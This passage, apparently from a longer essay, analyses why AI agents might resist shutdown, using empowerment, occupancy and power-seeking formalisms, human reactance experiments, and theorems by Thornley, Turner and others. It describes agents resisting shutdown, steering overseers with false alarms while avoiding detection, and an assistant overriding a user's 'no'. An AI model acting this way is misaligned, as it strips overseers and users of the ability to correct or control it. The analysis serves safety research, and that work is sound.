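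An agent's sensors determine which outcomes count toward its score. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid and gave the agent a five-step horizon. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, its score reached 7.79 bits near the box, compared with 5.93 far away. When they removed its ability to sense the box, it scored 5.93 in every cell.

Sensors can hide a shutdown in the same way. Suppose the agent on the grid senses only its position, and the watcher leaves it standing where it stopped. The five cells that trigger shutdown then count as ordinary destinations, so the watcher's rule doesn't lower the agent's empowerment. Salge and colleagues' agent had the same problem because it counted only locations. It included a cell beside the lava in its total, even though it would die there. It still avoided stepping into such a cell, since it could reach nowhere else from there.

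An agent also needs to know its current situation. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* distinguishes context-free empowerment, which measures an agent's general ability to affect what it senses, from context-dependent empowerment, which depends on the state of its surroundings. Only context-dependent empowerment can guide the agent's choices. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that doesn't know where it is on an endless grid. It can't predict its position after any move, so its context-free empowerment is zero, and by that measure it would gain nothing by staying switched on.

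Agents with many actions usually have to estimate their scores. The agent in the block world had about 15 quadrillion possible sequences and tried 1,000 of them at random. Random sampling tends to miss outcomes that few sequences lead to, so the estimates are too low, especially where outcomes are hard to find. On the grid, 50 random sequences would almost certainly include one that returns to the starting cell, but would have only a one-in-three chance of including the single sequence that goes three cells north. In the block world, random errors were also large enough to change which action scored highest. An agent that estimates this way might miss the small gain from disabling a switch that its watcher rarely uses.

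Agents that learn to estimate their empowerment from their own experience also tend to underestimate it. Belikov explains that a learning agent measures how much information its current behaviour carries into the next state, whereas empowerment depends on the distribution over actions, *p*(*a*), that maximises this information. An agent with a narrow routine may therefore underestimate what it would lose by being shut down.

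### Counting the whole path

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues designed their simulations to test an alternative to empowerment, called the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent tries to keep its future behaviour as varied as possible for as long as possible. The value of a state *s* is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big(\alpha\,H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

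where the agent starts in *s* and *t* counts the steps from then on. *H*(*A*|*s*ₜ) measures how varied the agent's actions are at step *t*, and *H*(*S*′|*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the importance of each. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and 𝔼 means the average over possible futures. Unlike empowerment, this value depends on what the agent will actually do, and it adds up every step instead of considering only the last.

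With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the agent on the open grid does best by choosing among its five actions at random, which contributes 2.32 bits at the first step and 23.2 bits in total.

| Situation | Occupancy value in bits | Share of the open grid's value |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 23.2 | 100% |
| Two-step pause | 18.8 | 81% |
| Locked in a two-by-two room, if moves into walls don't count as actions | 15.8 | 68% |
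| Locked in a two-by-two room, if they do | 23.2 | 100% |
| Timer that cuts the power after ten steps | 15.1 | 65% |
| Already off | 0 | 0% |

Permanent shutdown scores zero on both measures. Because this agent has no fixed horizon, the ten-step timer immediately lowers its score by 35 per cent, so it has a reason to stop the timer straight away. The empowerment-driven agent would ignore the timer for six moves.

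Confinement may not matter to the agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote let their agent walk into walls, which leaves it in the same cell but still counts as an action, so an agent in a locked room can vary its actions as much as a free one. With β at 0, it loses nothing by being locked up if it has enough food.

When β, the weight on unpredictability, is above 0, the agent values unpredictable results, which an empowerment-driven agent would avoid. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent access to a room where every action moved it to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher β were more drawn to the room. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food in the room.

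In another test by the same researchers, a cat chased the agent and killed it on contact, but couldn't enter a small safe area. The agent often teased the cat and then ran around an obstacle with the cat behind it, which left the food unguarded. It tended to run away when its energy was high and risked getting caught in order to eat when its energy was low. It received no reward for eating or escaping.

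Kiefer argues that such behaviour depends on a survival instinct implicit in how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave a dead agent only one action, staying where it is, which guarantees that their agent will avoid dying whenever it can. The grid calculations likewise treat "off" as permanent, and would score the same switch as a pause if an engineer restarted the agent two steps later.

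## Does either kind of resistance aim at control as such?

Dina objected to her manager deciding when she went home, but she would have left a flooded building at the same hour without complaint. One way to detect resistance like hers is to change who imposes a restriction, or what it costs, and keep everything else the same. Six cases do this:

1. A master could interfere with someone at any time but never does.
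2. A fallen tree blocks a path, or a guard under orders blocks it.
3. Someone enforces an order to do what a person was going to do anyway.
4. Someone removes an option that nobody wants.
5. A person imposes a limit on herself.
6. An overseer closes one door and opens two.

The bit values in the table are for an agent on the open grid that senses only its position and looks three steps ahead. It therefore starts with 25 reachable cells, or 4.64 bits. Each path, option or door stands for one cell at the edge of the agent's reach. In case 3, an escort marches the agent three cells north and allows no other move. These figures are illustrative arithmetic.

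| Case | Change in empowerment (bits) | Reactance theory predicts | Option-loss aversion predicts | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Master who never interferes | 0 | Reactance, if his power seems to threaten a freedom | No effect, since no option is disappearing | Indirect: one success and two failures in experiments on implied threats |
| 2. Tree or guard | −0.06 for either | More reactance to the guard, who may give further orders | The same effort to save the path from either | Tested: workers reacted to a minimum only if an employer chose it |
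| 3. Order to do the same anyway | −4.64 | Reactance, since the alternatives have gone | Effort to keep the alternatives | Tested: Sensenig and Brehm found a clear reaction only in people who expected more orders |
| 4. Loss of an unwanted option | −0.06 | Little reactance, since the freedom matters little | Overpayment to keep it | Tested: students in Bern became less generous, and players paid to save doors of no extra value |
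| 5. Self-imposed limit | −0.06 | Some reactance, since choosing one thing rules out another | The same as for any other loss | Partly tested: people showed signs of reactance after making their own decisions |
| 6. One door closes, two open | +0.06 | Depends on the importance of the closed door | One loss may outweigh two gains | Indirect: students who owned a pen were less willing to give it up for two chocolate bars |

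### What the agent's score leaves out

The tree and the guard each leave the agent with 24 of its 25 cells, so it loses log₂ 25 − log₂ 24, or 0.06 bits, in both cases. The empowerment formula contains only the probabilities of the agent's later sensor readings given its actions, so it has no term for who changed those probabilities or why. The score stays the same even if the guard explains that the bridge ahead is unsafe.

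If anything, the agent slightly prefers the guard to the tree, whereas most people would presumably prefer the tree. Suppose the guard, unlike the tree, shouts whenever the agent tries to pass, and the agent can hear him. The agent can then distinguish being stopped with a shout from being stopped in silence, so it again has 25 possible outcomes and has lost nothing.

The guard matters to the agent only because he physically stops it. A "no entry" sign with nobody behind it changes no probabilities, so the agent would lose nothing by walking past it. But people can get angry at a leaflet even when it takes nothing away from them.

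A limit the agent imposes on itself counts like any other loss if the agent can't undo it. A woman who gives a friend her car keys before a party loses the option of driving home, and she wants to lose it. The agent has no way to represent wanting to lose an option. It would score the missing keys as it would score stolen ones, and would hand them over only to prevent a larger loss. It would not score a diet as a restriction, because the dieter can still open the fridge.

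The agent also ignores how much an option matters. It loses 0.06 bits whether it loses the cell with the best view or a cell full of broken glass. Reactance theory predicts that people will care about the difference. The students in Bern don't fit that prediction well, since they reacted to losing an option they hardly wanted, but distrust may explain their reaction.

The escort in case 3 has the largest effect. The agent ends up exactly where it was going, but its score falls to zero, as it would if someone had switched it off. Empowerment depends on what the agent could have done instead, and the escort leaves it no alternatives. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee from a machine three cells to the north would have no reason to resist the escort. The empowerment-driven agent does have a reason, but it is the loss of options rather than having to take orders, since a landslide that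 left only a chute leading north would lower its score by the same 4.64 bits.

### A measure of other people's influence

Someone could write down a formula that does respond to the source of a restriction. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, proposed one to explain why people value making decisions themselves. They distinguish freedom, which is one's influence over one's own outcomes, from power, which is influence over someone else's, and from interference, which is other people's influence over one's own. They measure interference as

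$$I = \sum_{j}\sum_{t}\sum_{o} g(o,t)\,p(o,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(o\mid t)}{p(o)}$$

- *j* runs through the other people, but not through chance events.
- *t* is what person *j* might prefer.
- *o* is what might happen to the person whose interference we are measuring.
- *p* is how likely that person thinks each possibility is.
- *g* is a weight for how much each combination matters.

The fraction has the same form as the one in the empowerment formula, but with another person's preferences in place of the agent's own actions. Suppose I will get either tea or coffee, and my host is equally likely to want me to have either. With *g* set to 1, the interference is 1 bit if he always gets his way and about 0.19 bits if he gets it three times out of four. If he tosses a coin instead, the interference is zero, although I have no more choice than before. A fallen tree also counts as zero interference,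 because the sum leaves out chance.

An agent with a penalty on this quantity would resemble Dina much more than the office robot does. It would object to the guard but not to the tree. But the measure depends on how outcomes vary with someone's preferences, so a tyrant whose wishes were completely fixed and known in advance would score zero. To avoid this, the calculation has to include preferences he might have had but doesn't. Neri and Rommeswinkel say their model can include such hypothetical preferences when measuring freedom.

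They then tested which of these three things people care about. One of two players bids between 0 and 100 for the right to pick one of two cards. A computer draws a random price, and if the bid is high enough, the bidder buys the right at that price. Otherwise the other player picks. One card pays the bidder more, but neither player can see which card the other prefers.

In one round, the better card pays the bidder 100 and the worse one 30. A bidder who wins the right can take the 100, while one who loses it can expect 65 on average, because the other player is equally likely to pick either card. The right is therefore worth 35 to a bidder who doesn't mind risk. After allowing for attitudes to risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated that bidders valued the right at an extra 20 per cent or so of the gap between the payoffs, or about 14 in this round.

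To find out why, they varied what the right gave the bidder. In some rounds, the other player earned 70 whichever card the bidder picked, so the right gave the bidder no power. In one version, the bidder's box contained a single card, so winning left the bidder nothing to choose but still stopped the other player from choosing for both of them. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of bidders, depending on the analysis. The evidence that bidders wanted freedom or power was weak.

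This is some of the best evidence for resistance to control as such, because the other player had no reason to distrust the bidder and no way of knowing which card would hurt. But the bidders never faced a machine that picked cards at random, so they might have disliked any process that didn't let them choose.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did use a machine. Their participants in France and Japan chose a risky project and how much effort to put into it. They also stated the minimum effort an agent would have to make for them to let the agent decide instead. Later, they valued two lotteries, one equivalent to keeping control and the other to giving it up on those terms, without knowing the connection. Someone who valued the first at 140 points and the second at 160 had in effect required 20 extra points to give up control.

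The agent was a person in one version and a computer program in another. In a third, a program decided on behalf of a person who did nothing. If people mainly disliked interference by others, they should have given up the decision more readily when the agent was a program. But Ferreira and colleagues found only one significant motive, self-reliance, a desire to carry out one's own decision, which people can have even when no other person is involved.

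The two results may be compatible. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a desire to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the desire for independence. Their participants had chosen a project before learning whose choice would count, while Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders didn't yet know which card they wanted. People may therefore care more about who decides when they don't yet have a plan to carry out.

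*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* also found a desire to do things oneself. About 14 per cent of participants resisted a paternalist's intervention even when the paternalist would never find out, which was significantly higher than the rate of mistakes. They couldn't have been sending the paternalist a message, so the paper concludes that they wanted to have authored the solution themselves. It also cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could adjust the result slightly. Using an algorithm doesn't involve taking orders, so wanting authorship seems to be a separate motive from disliking being under someone's command.

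The evidence on legitimacy is less clear. Sittenthaler and colleagues found that a landlord's explanation delayed the rise in people's heart rates but did not reduce their reported anger. An explanation could not produce even a delay in the empowerment-driven agent.

### A master who never interferes

Case 1 comes from a dispute about the nature of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at will. Pettit calls being subject to such power domination. On his view, known as republicanism, freedom is the absence of domination.

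Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, identify two requirements in this view. First, non-interference must be robust, so that it would continue even if the master's mood changed or the slave stopped pleasing him. Second, only arbitrary power dominates, meaning power that its holder can use at will and with impunity, without any institution forcing him to respect the other person's interests. A judge who can send people to prison therefore need not dominate them, if the law holds the judge to account.

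Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer reply that the slave's situation is bad because of the options he is likely to lose. The first part of their reply is that a slave has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person, even if his master never locks him up. He may avoid interference only because he never does anything his master dislikes. He can speak his mind or visit his family next week, but he can't do both if speaking his mind would get him locked up.

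The grid can represent this part of the reply. Suppose a master would permanently freeze the agent as soon as it moved north, but the agent never does. An observer would see no interference. With a horizon of one step, the agent detects no loss, because it can still reach all five cells, including the one to the north. With a horizon of three, it can reach 21 cells instead of 25, because it can't go north and then carry on, so it loses 0.25 bits. With a horizon of ten, it can reach 140 cells instead of 221 and loses 0.66 bits. An agent that looks far enough ahead can therefore detect a loss from a power that the master never uses.

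The other part of the reply is that Carter and Kramer count each possible interference in proportion to its probability. A slave is normally much more likely than a free person to suffer interference, because even a kind master might change his mind, sell him or die. A slave could be almost as free as anyone else only if his master was extremely unlikely to interfere whatever the slave did, to sell him, or to die without arranging his release. Carter and Shnayderman call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

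The empowerment-driven agent rates masters by how likely they are to switch it off, much as Carter and Kramer recommend. It loses less empowerment under a watcher who is less likely to do so, and it has no reason to escape from one who certainly never will. Pettit would still call the agent's position domination, at least if the agent were a person.

Republicans answer that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them, even if that interference is very improbable. As Goldwater explains, Pettit thinks a slave is necessarily unfree, whereas on the probability account this depends on the facts of each case. Even when that account correctly implies that a slave is unfree, Pettit would say it does so for the wrong reason.

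Carter and Shnayderman object that if mere possibility were enough to make people unfree, nobody would ever be free, because there is always some chance that a group will seize the state and gain absolute power over its citizens. The problem gets worse for Christian List and Laura Valentini, who keep the robustness requirement but drop the requirement that the power be arbitrary. On their view, Carter and Shnayderman argue, a man whose wife could easily stab him while he naps would be as unfree as a slave. A slave with a brutal master would also be no less free than one with a kind master, since neither would have any freedom.

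Pettit can avoid the example of Mark because Mark's wife would face punishment. But he does so by asking whether she has to answer to anyone, which is a question about the relationship between two people that counting reachable futures can't answer. *Domination and Freedom* describes the difference in its subtitle as one of "quality, not quantity", and argues that a benevolent master can fundamentally affect the quality of a slave's freedom without changing its amount.

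Philosophers can disagree about what freedom is and still agree about what people resist. If a person becomes convinced that her master will never interfere and relaxes, she was responding to the probability of losing options, whereas if she remains just as determined to leave, she was responding to domination. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because few people can be certain what someone with power over them will do. Kramer notes that anyone who wants to make oppression less likely will usually try to prevent others from accumulating the power to oppress. A person concerned only with probabilities would therefore often act like a republican.

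### Levels and reference points

In case 6, the agent goes from 25 cells to 26 and gains 0.06 bits. It doesn't matter that the same overseer also closed a door. A person might see a loss and two gains, and give the loss more weight.

In the mug experiment, owners typically wanted about 2.3 times as much for a mug as choosers thought it was worth. If people weighed doors in the same way, losing one would count as −2.3 and gaining two as +2, so they would refuse to give up one door for two others. People may value doors differently from mugs, but the example shows how someone could resist an overseer who leaves her with more options than before.

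The empowerment-driven agent isn't loss-averse, because it has no reference point. It chooses its next state by comparing the scores of the states it could enter, without using its current score. Subtracting the current score from each of those scores would lower them all equally and leave their order unchanged.

For the same reason, the agent would set the same price for selling a door as for buying it back. Going from 25 cells to 24 loses 0.06 bits, and going back to 25 regains the same amount.

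However, the logarithm can look like loss aversion when few options remain. An agent with two options loses 1 bit if one of them disappears, but gains only 0.58 bits if it acquires a third. The loss is about 1.7 times the gain, which is not far from the ratio for mugs. Unlike loss aversion, this asymmetry arises because each extra option adds less than the one before it. If the lost option is returned, the agent regains the full bit, while a loss-averse person would value the return at less than the loss.

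This feature of the logarithm also means that the agent loses the most bits when it loses its last options. If someone closes the grid one cell at a time, the first closure removes 0.06 bits, while the last, from two cells to one, removes 1 bit, more than a fifth of the agent's original total. An agent of this kind would hardly react to the early steps of a gradual confinement and would react strongly to the late ones. A person might do the reverse if she could tell from the first closure what was coming.

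Shin and Ariely's experiment with doors that could be reopened shows a more direct difference between people and the agent. Players kept switching to stop doors from vanishing even when they could bring them back for free, whereas an agent that looked far enough ahead would let those doors vanish.

### An overseer the agent can steer

In Case 6, an overseer can make the agent welcome supervision by offering it more options than supervision takes away. This is less reassuring than it might seem, because those options can include ways to influence the overseer.

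The agent with a box on its grid had more empowerment near the box when it could both push and see it. A box that couldn't be moved got in the way, lowering the agent's empowerment from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. Klyubin and colleagues describe the movable box as an extra reservoir of empowerment, because each position of the box is another outcome the agent can bring about.

If we replace the box with a person, an overseer who stands in the way and can't be persuaded to move is an obstacle, while one whose behaviour depends on what the agent does adds to the outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose the agent on the three-step grid can send its overseer to either of two posts, regardless of its own moves, and can see where he ends up. It now has 25 × 2 = 50 possible outcomes and scores 5.64 bits, one bit more than it would alone. Even if this overseer closed 12 of the 25 cells, the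 agent would have 13 × 2 = 26 outcomes, one more than it had without him.

The agent therefore has a reason to accept a lot of restriction from an overseer it can steer, and a reason to make its overseer easier to steer. Under the formula, all ways of steering count equally as influence, so a false alarm that brings a technician to a spot counts just as much as a truthful report of a leak there. The false alarm is more useful to the agent because it works when there is no leak, so the agent would prefer a technician who comes at every alarm to one who checks first.

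Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility include not manipulating or deceiving the programmers, so an agent could leave its off switch alone and still fail to be corrigible. Such an agent might be hard to identify, because someone looking for resistance would see it cooperating with its overseer and even keeping him nearby.

Applying the result to people is an extrapolation, because people can notice that they are being steered and a box can't. A technician who discovers the false alarms will stop responding to them. The agent would then lose influence, so if it could predict this, it would have a reason to avoid detection. An agent that couldn't predict people's behaviour would gain little from trying to steer them. Not all steering is manipulation. An overseer who listens to good objections is easier to influence than one who ignores them, but is probably also a better overseer.

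An empowerment-driven agent would value power over others like any other influence, but people don't seem to. Neri and Rommeswinkel found only weak evidence that bidders wanted power over the other player, and Ferreira and colleagues found no significant desire for it. Both studies removed the money and status that power usually brings, and people may want power mostly for those.

### The argument, premise by premise

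The six cases support an argument that neither reactance nor the pursuit of empowerment is purely resistance to control as such:

1. Resistance to control as such is a response to someone else being in command, and it persists when the restriction costs no valued option and no goal.
2. If a kind of resistance were purely of this sort, it would appear when someone else was in command and disappear when nobody was.
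3. An empowerment-driven agent resists losses that nobody imposes, and accepts command that costs it no bits.
4. Reactance can arise when nobody else is in command, and depends on what the person stands to lose.
5. So neither is purely resistance to control as such.

The definition should count only options that we can describe without mentioning who decides. That includes leaving at half past five, but not leaving at half past five because Dina chose to. Without this restriction, Dina could object that every command removes an option, that of deciding for herself, and then no case could ever meet the definition.

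The claim about when pure resistance would appear is sound, but it sets a demanding standard. If the tenant misses the terrace and also resents the landlord, her resistance would fail the test even though much of it is aimed at him, because some of it would remain if a storm had wrecked the terrace. The argument can therefore show only that control isn't the whole explanation.

Under the formula, the agent responds to losing options, whatever causes the loss. A tree that blocks its path is as bad for it as a guard who does, and it welcomes an overseer who gives it more options than he takes away. An agent that wrongly expects a harmless watcher to switch it off would resist him, but it would be responding to the loss it expects. It would resist being shut down by a faulty battery in the same way.

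The premise about reactance is the weakest. People showed signs of reactance after making their own decisions, when nobody else had restricted them, but an opponent could say that this was regret and had little to do with the anger people feel towards a landlord. Reactance also depends on how important the freedom is, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who cared only about not being under command might still resist an order about whom to marry more than an order about lunch, because the first gives another person control over far more of her life.

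Sensenig and Brehm's study has a similar ambiguity. The women who expected more orders stood to lose more choices, but they were also under more control. The women who expected a single order are more informative, because they too were under a stranger's control and showed no clear reaction. With about 30 women in each group, though, the study could have missed a small reaction.

The conclusion is therefore secure for the agent and probable for people. People may well have some resistance to control as such among their other motives, since workers stopped reacting to a minimum when no employer had chosen it, and bidders paid extra to stop a stranger from picking their card. The empowerment-driven agent has no such motive, because nothing in its formula refers to another person's command.

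## Would an agent without an option bonus accept shutdown?

If the designers of the office robot deleted its option bonus and rewarded it only for delivering coffee, it would no longer have a reason to avoid most restrictions. It would accept a locked door to a room it never needs, for example. But it would still avoid the corridor with the wall switch, because it can't deliver coffee without power.

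This is instrumental resistance, and its strength depends on the task. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a technician will switch it off on the direct route. That route is worth 0.8 points on average. A longer route avoids the technician but carries a 5 per cent risk of spilling the coffee, so the robot takes it for an average of 0.95 points. If a second robot stood ready to finish the delivery, and the first robot's reward counted that delivery too, the direct route would be worth a full point and the first robot would have no reason to avoid the technician. An agent with an option bonus would still have a reason, because being switched off would remove its own options even if the second robot delivered the coffee.

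An agent whose goal has no natural end always has a reason to stay on. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which an agent (the "child") earns an ordinary reward at each step, but an overseer (the "mother") sometimes interrupts it. The child can use one step to switch her off permanently. It also earns a reward for serving her requests, but switching her off earns it more if that reward is less than about 82 per cent of the ordinary one. When the ordinary reward was high, agents often switched her off in every run of some versions, but almost never did in other versions.

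### Leave, prevent or cause

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wide class of agents, whatever their goals. In his model, people may press an agent's shutdown button at the next step. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. This table gives an example with two agents. One values staying on at 10 points and shutdown at 4, and the other values staying on at 4 and shutdown at 10.

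| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value to the agent that prefers staying on | Value to the agent that prefers shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Prevent | 10% | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Cause | 90% | 4.6 | 9.4 |

Neither agent leaves the button alone. Only an agent that valued both outcomes equally would have no reason to influence it.

Thornley's first theorem shows that this doesn't depend on the numbers, or even on the agent giving outcomes numerical values. It requires six assumptions, which in plain words are as follows:

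1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't change when other options become available.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it likes equally.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
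6. It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

An agent that thinks ahead treats each action as a gamble between shutdown and staying on. Since it doesn't mind tampering in itself, the gambles differ only in their odds, and it picks the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

The agent would have the same reason to prevent a shutdown triggered by lightning as one triggered by a person pressing the button. Its resistance is therefore instrumental, and an agent whose prospects are bad enough will try to cause its own shutdown for the same kind of reason.

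### Thirty pairs out of thirty-six

Designers might try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by making an agent indifferent to shutdown. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is hard if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or values them equally.

Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer for any given length of life, and its designers make it indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts. It must then prefer a long life with four facts to a short life with three, so if it expects to discover one more fact by staying on, it has a reason to resist shutdown. If each life can contain from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. Thornley proposes giving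 up completeness by training agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths.

The agent may still leave the button alone if tampering means giving up too much. Thornley's third theorem concerns how much it would give up. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes modest patience. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately after finding 50 facts and spending one more step finding nothing. It will then give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Designers can make an agent less willing to make this sacrifice by making it less patient, but this also makes it worse at any job that takes time.

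### Shuffling the rewards

These theorems show how an agent acts on a preference about shutdown, but not which preference it is likely to have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) approaches that question by examining how many possible goals make it best to avoid shutdown.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to any of nine places and stay there as long as it likes. Ten different rewards are assigned at random, one to each place and one to shutdown. If shutdown gives its reward at every later step, as each place does, a perfectly patient agent will choose the option with the highest reward, which has only a one in ten chance of being shutdown.

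Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent can fully observe them and acts perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of perfect action and found the same tendency in a range of imperfect decision-makers whose choices would change if someone changed their goals.

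Designers, however, train an agent until it behaves as they want, rather than assigning rewards at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that this may not help in a new situation, because several goals can fit the same training. They cited an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

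Suppose the ten cards lie on states that the agent never visited in training. Shuffling them doesn't affect how well the agent performed in training, so every deal fits its training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one of these goals at random. They then pair the goals as follows:

1. Take any goal that makes the agent choose shutdown.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the first place. A patient agent will now go there instead.
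3. Go back to the original goal and do the same with each of the other eight places.

Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has nine counterparts that don't, and no two goals share a counterpart. So at most one goal in ten favours shutdown. With *n* places, the limit is one in *n* + 1.

The true share can be much smaller, because shutdown gives its reward only once in the model, while the agent can collect a place's reward repeatedly. If the cards run from 1 to 10, a patient agent never chooses shutdown, since even a single reward of 10 is worth less than repeated rewards of 9. The share reaches one in ten if, for example, one card is worth 100 and the others nothing. The agent doesn't need to be extremely patient. A place that takes five steps to reach counts towards the nine as long as the agent values a reward at each step at more than about 73 per cent of the same reward one step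 earlier.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, several of which are substantial. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that nothing it can reach from the new situation is familiar from training, and that rewards are never negative. Without the last assumption, a robot that lost a point for every minute it spent on a job might prefer shutdown because it would stop the losses.

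### Attainable value and reachable outcomes

Turner and colleagues describe avoiding shutdown as a way of seeking power, which they define as the average value an agent could attain over a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

- *R* is a possible goal, written as a reward for each state, and 𝔼 takes the average over the chosen range of goals.
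- *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards if it pursued *R* perfectly. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards.
- *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't influence it.
- The fraction in front turns a total over the whole future into an amount per step.

If a perfectly patient agent can walk to any of *N* places and stay there, and each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is the average value of the highest reward, *N*/(*N* + 1). This table compares power with empowerment over a horizon long enough to reach every place.

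| Places within reach | Empowerment in bits | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.64 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 (shutdown) | 0 | 0.50 |

Shutdown scores lowest on both measures, but the measures differ on how much worse it is than confinement. An agent that maximised power would accept up to a 35 per cent risk of permanent shutdown to escape a locked room with four cells and regain access to 25, while the empowerment-driven agent would accept up to 57 per cent. The power-maximising agent would accept less risk because four cells already include a fairly good one for most goals.

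Unlike empowerment, power depends on the range of goals. If the only goal in the range were being off, shutdown would have the highest power of any state. Turner and colleagues prefer their measure partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon. They describe a small world in which an agent's empowerment keeps changing as the horizon switches between odd and even.

More importantly, an agent with an option bonus pursues options for their own sake, while an agent with an ordinary goal seeks power only when power helps it reach that goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which taking the path with more power usually doesn't help. One path lets the agent reach three final states, so its power is 0.75. The other leads more directly to two of those three, so its power is 0.67. For two-thirds of goals, the best final state is one of those two, so the agent should take the path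 with less power.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give, in which case we can't predict its choice from a general tendency to seek power. A robot choosing between a storeroom key and a computer password may face such a choice. Permanent shutdown is easier to rank, because the agent can do nothing afterward. The paper also argues that predictions become more reliable if agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

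### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he doubts they show that an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down, as many people use them to argue. He points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that a catastrophe would ruin a lot of them. So even if self-preservation serves one goal, it may not serve all of them together.

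Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does given its preferences about shutdown. Thorstad objects that those preferences may change when somebody asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to.

One reason such an agent might accept shutdown is that the request is evidence that staying on could be harmful. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 points and being off at 0. After an urgent request, it believes there is a 2 per cent chance that staying on will cause a disaster worth −1,000 points. Staying on is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10 points, so the agent prefers to be off. Thornley's theorem then implies that it will help to bring about its own shutdown.

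This agent would treat being switched off by a person differently from being switched off by lightning, because a person's decision to use the switch is evidence about whether the agent should continue. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot that is unsure what people want, makes the same distinction. Such a robot would guard against lightning but let a person switch it off, which is the opposite of how the tenant would react.

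The other reason is that an agent may care about honouring requests. It would then violate Thornley's third assumption, because it would prefer not to tamper with the button after someone had asked it to shut down, even if nothing else depended on this.

An obvious reply is that evidence of a disaster matters only to an agent that cares about the disaster. If the coffee robot values nothing but coffee, it learns from a request to stop that somebody wants it off, which may only give it a reason to hurry. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people could behave this way, but he thinks those who predict it need to defend the assumption that the agent would lack that concern. In his view, the claim that agents won't always do what people want is far from the claim that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

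An agent that does care about people may also have reason not to defer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth uses the example of Rob, an AI assistant that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her benefit could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and follows her answer, it avoids the bookings she would dislike, which raises the average to 40.5 (0.9 × 45).

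That advantage is small, and Neth points out that Rob might mishear her. With these numbers, asking and obeying becomes worse than booking without asking if Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob should book the hotel even after hearing "no". The "no" is probably genuine, but she would lose only 5 on average from a hotel she disliked, and would miss out on 45 if Rob had misheard and didn't book.

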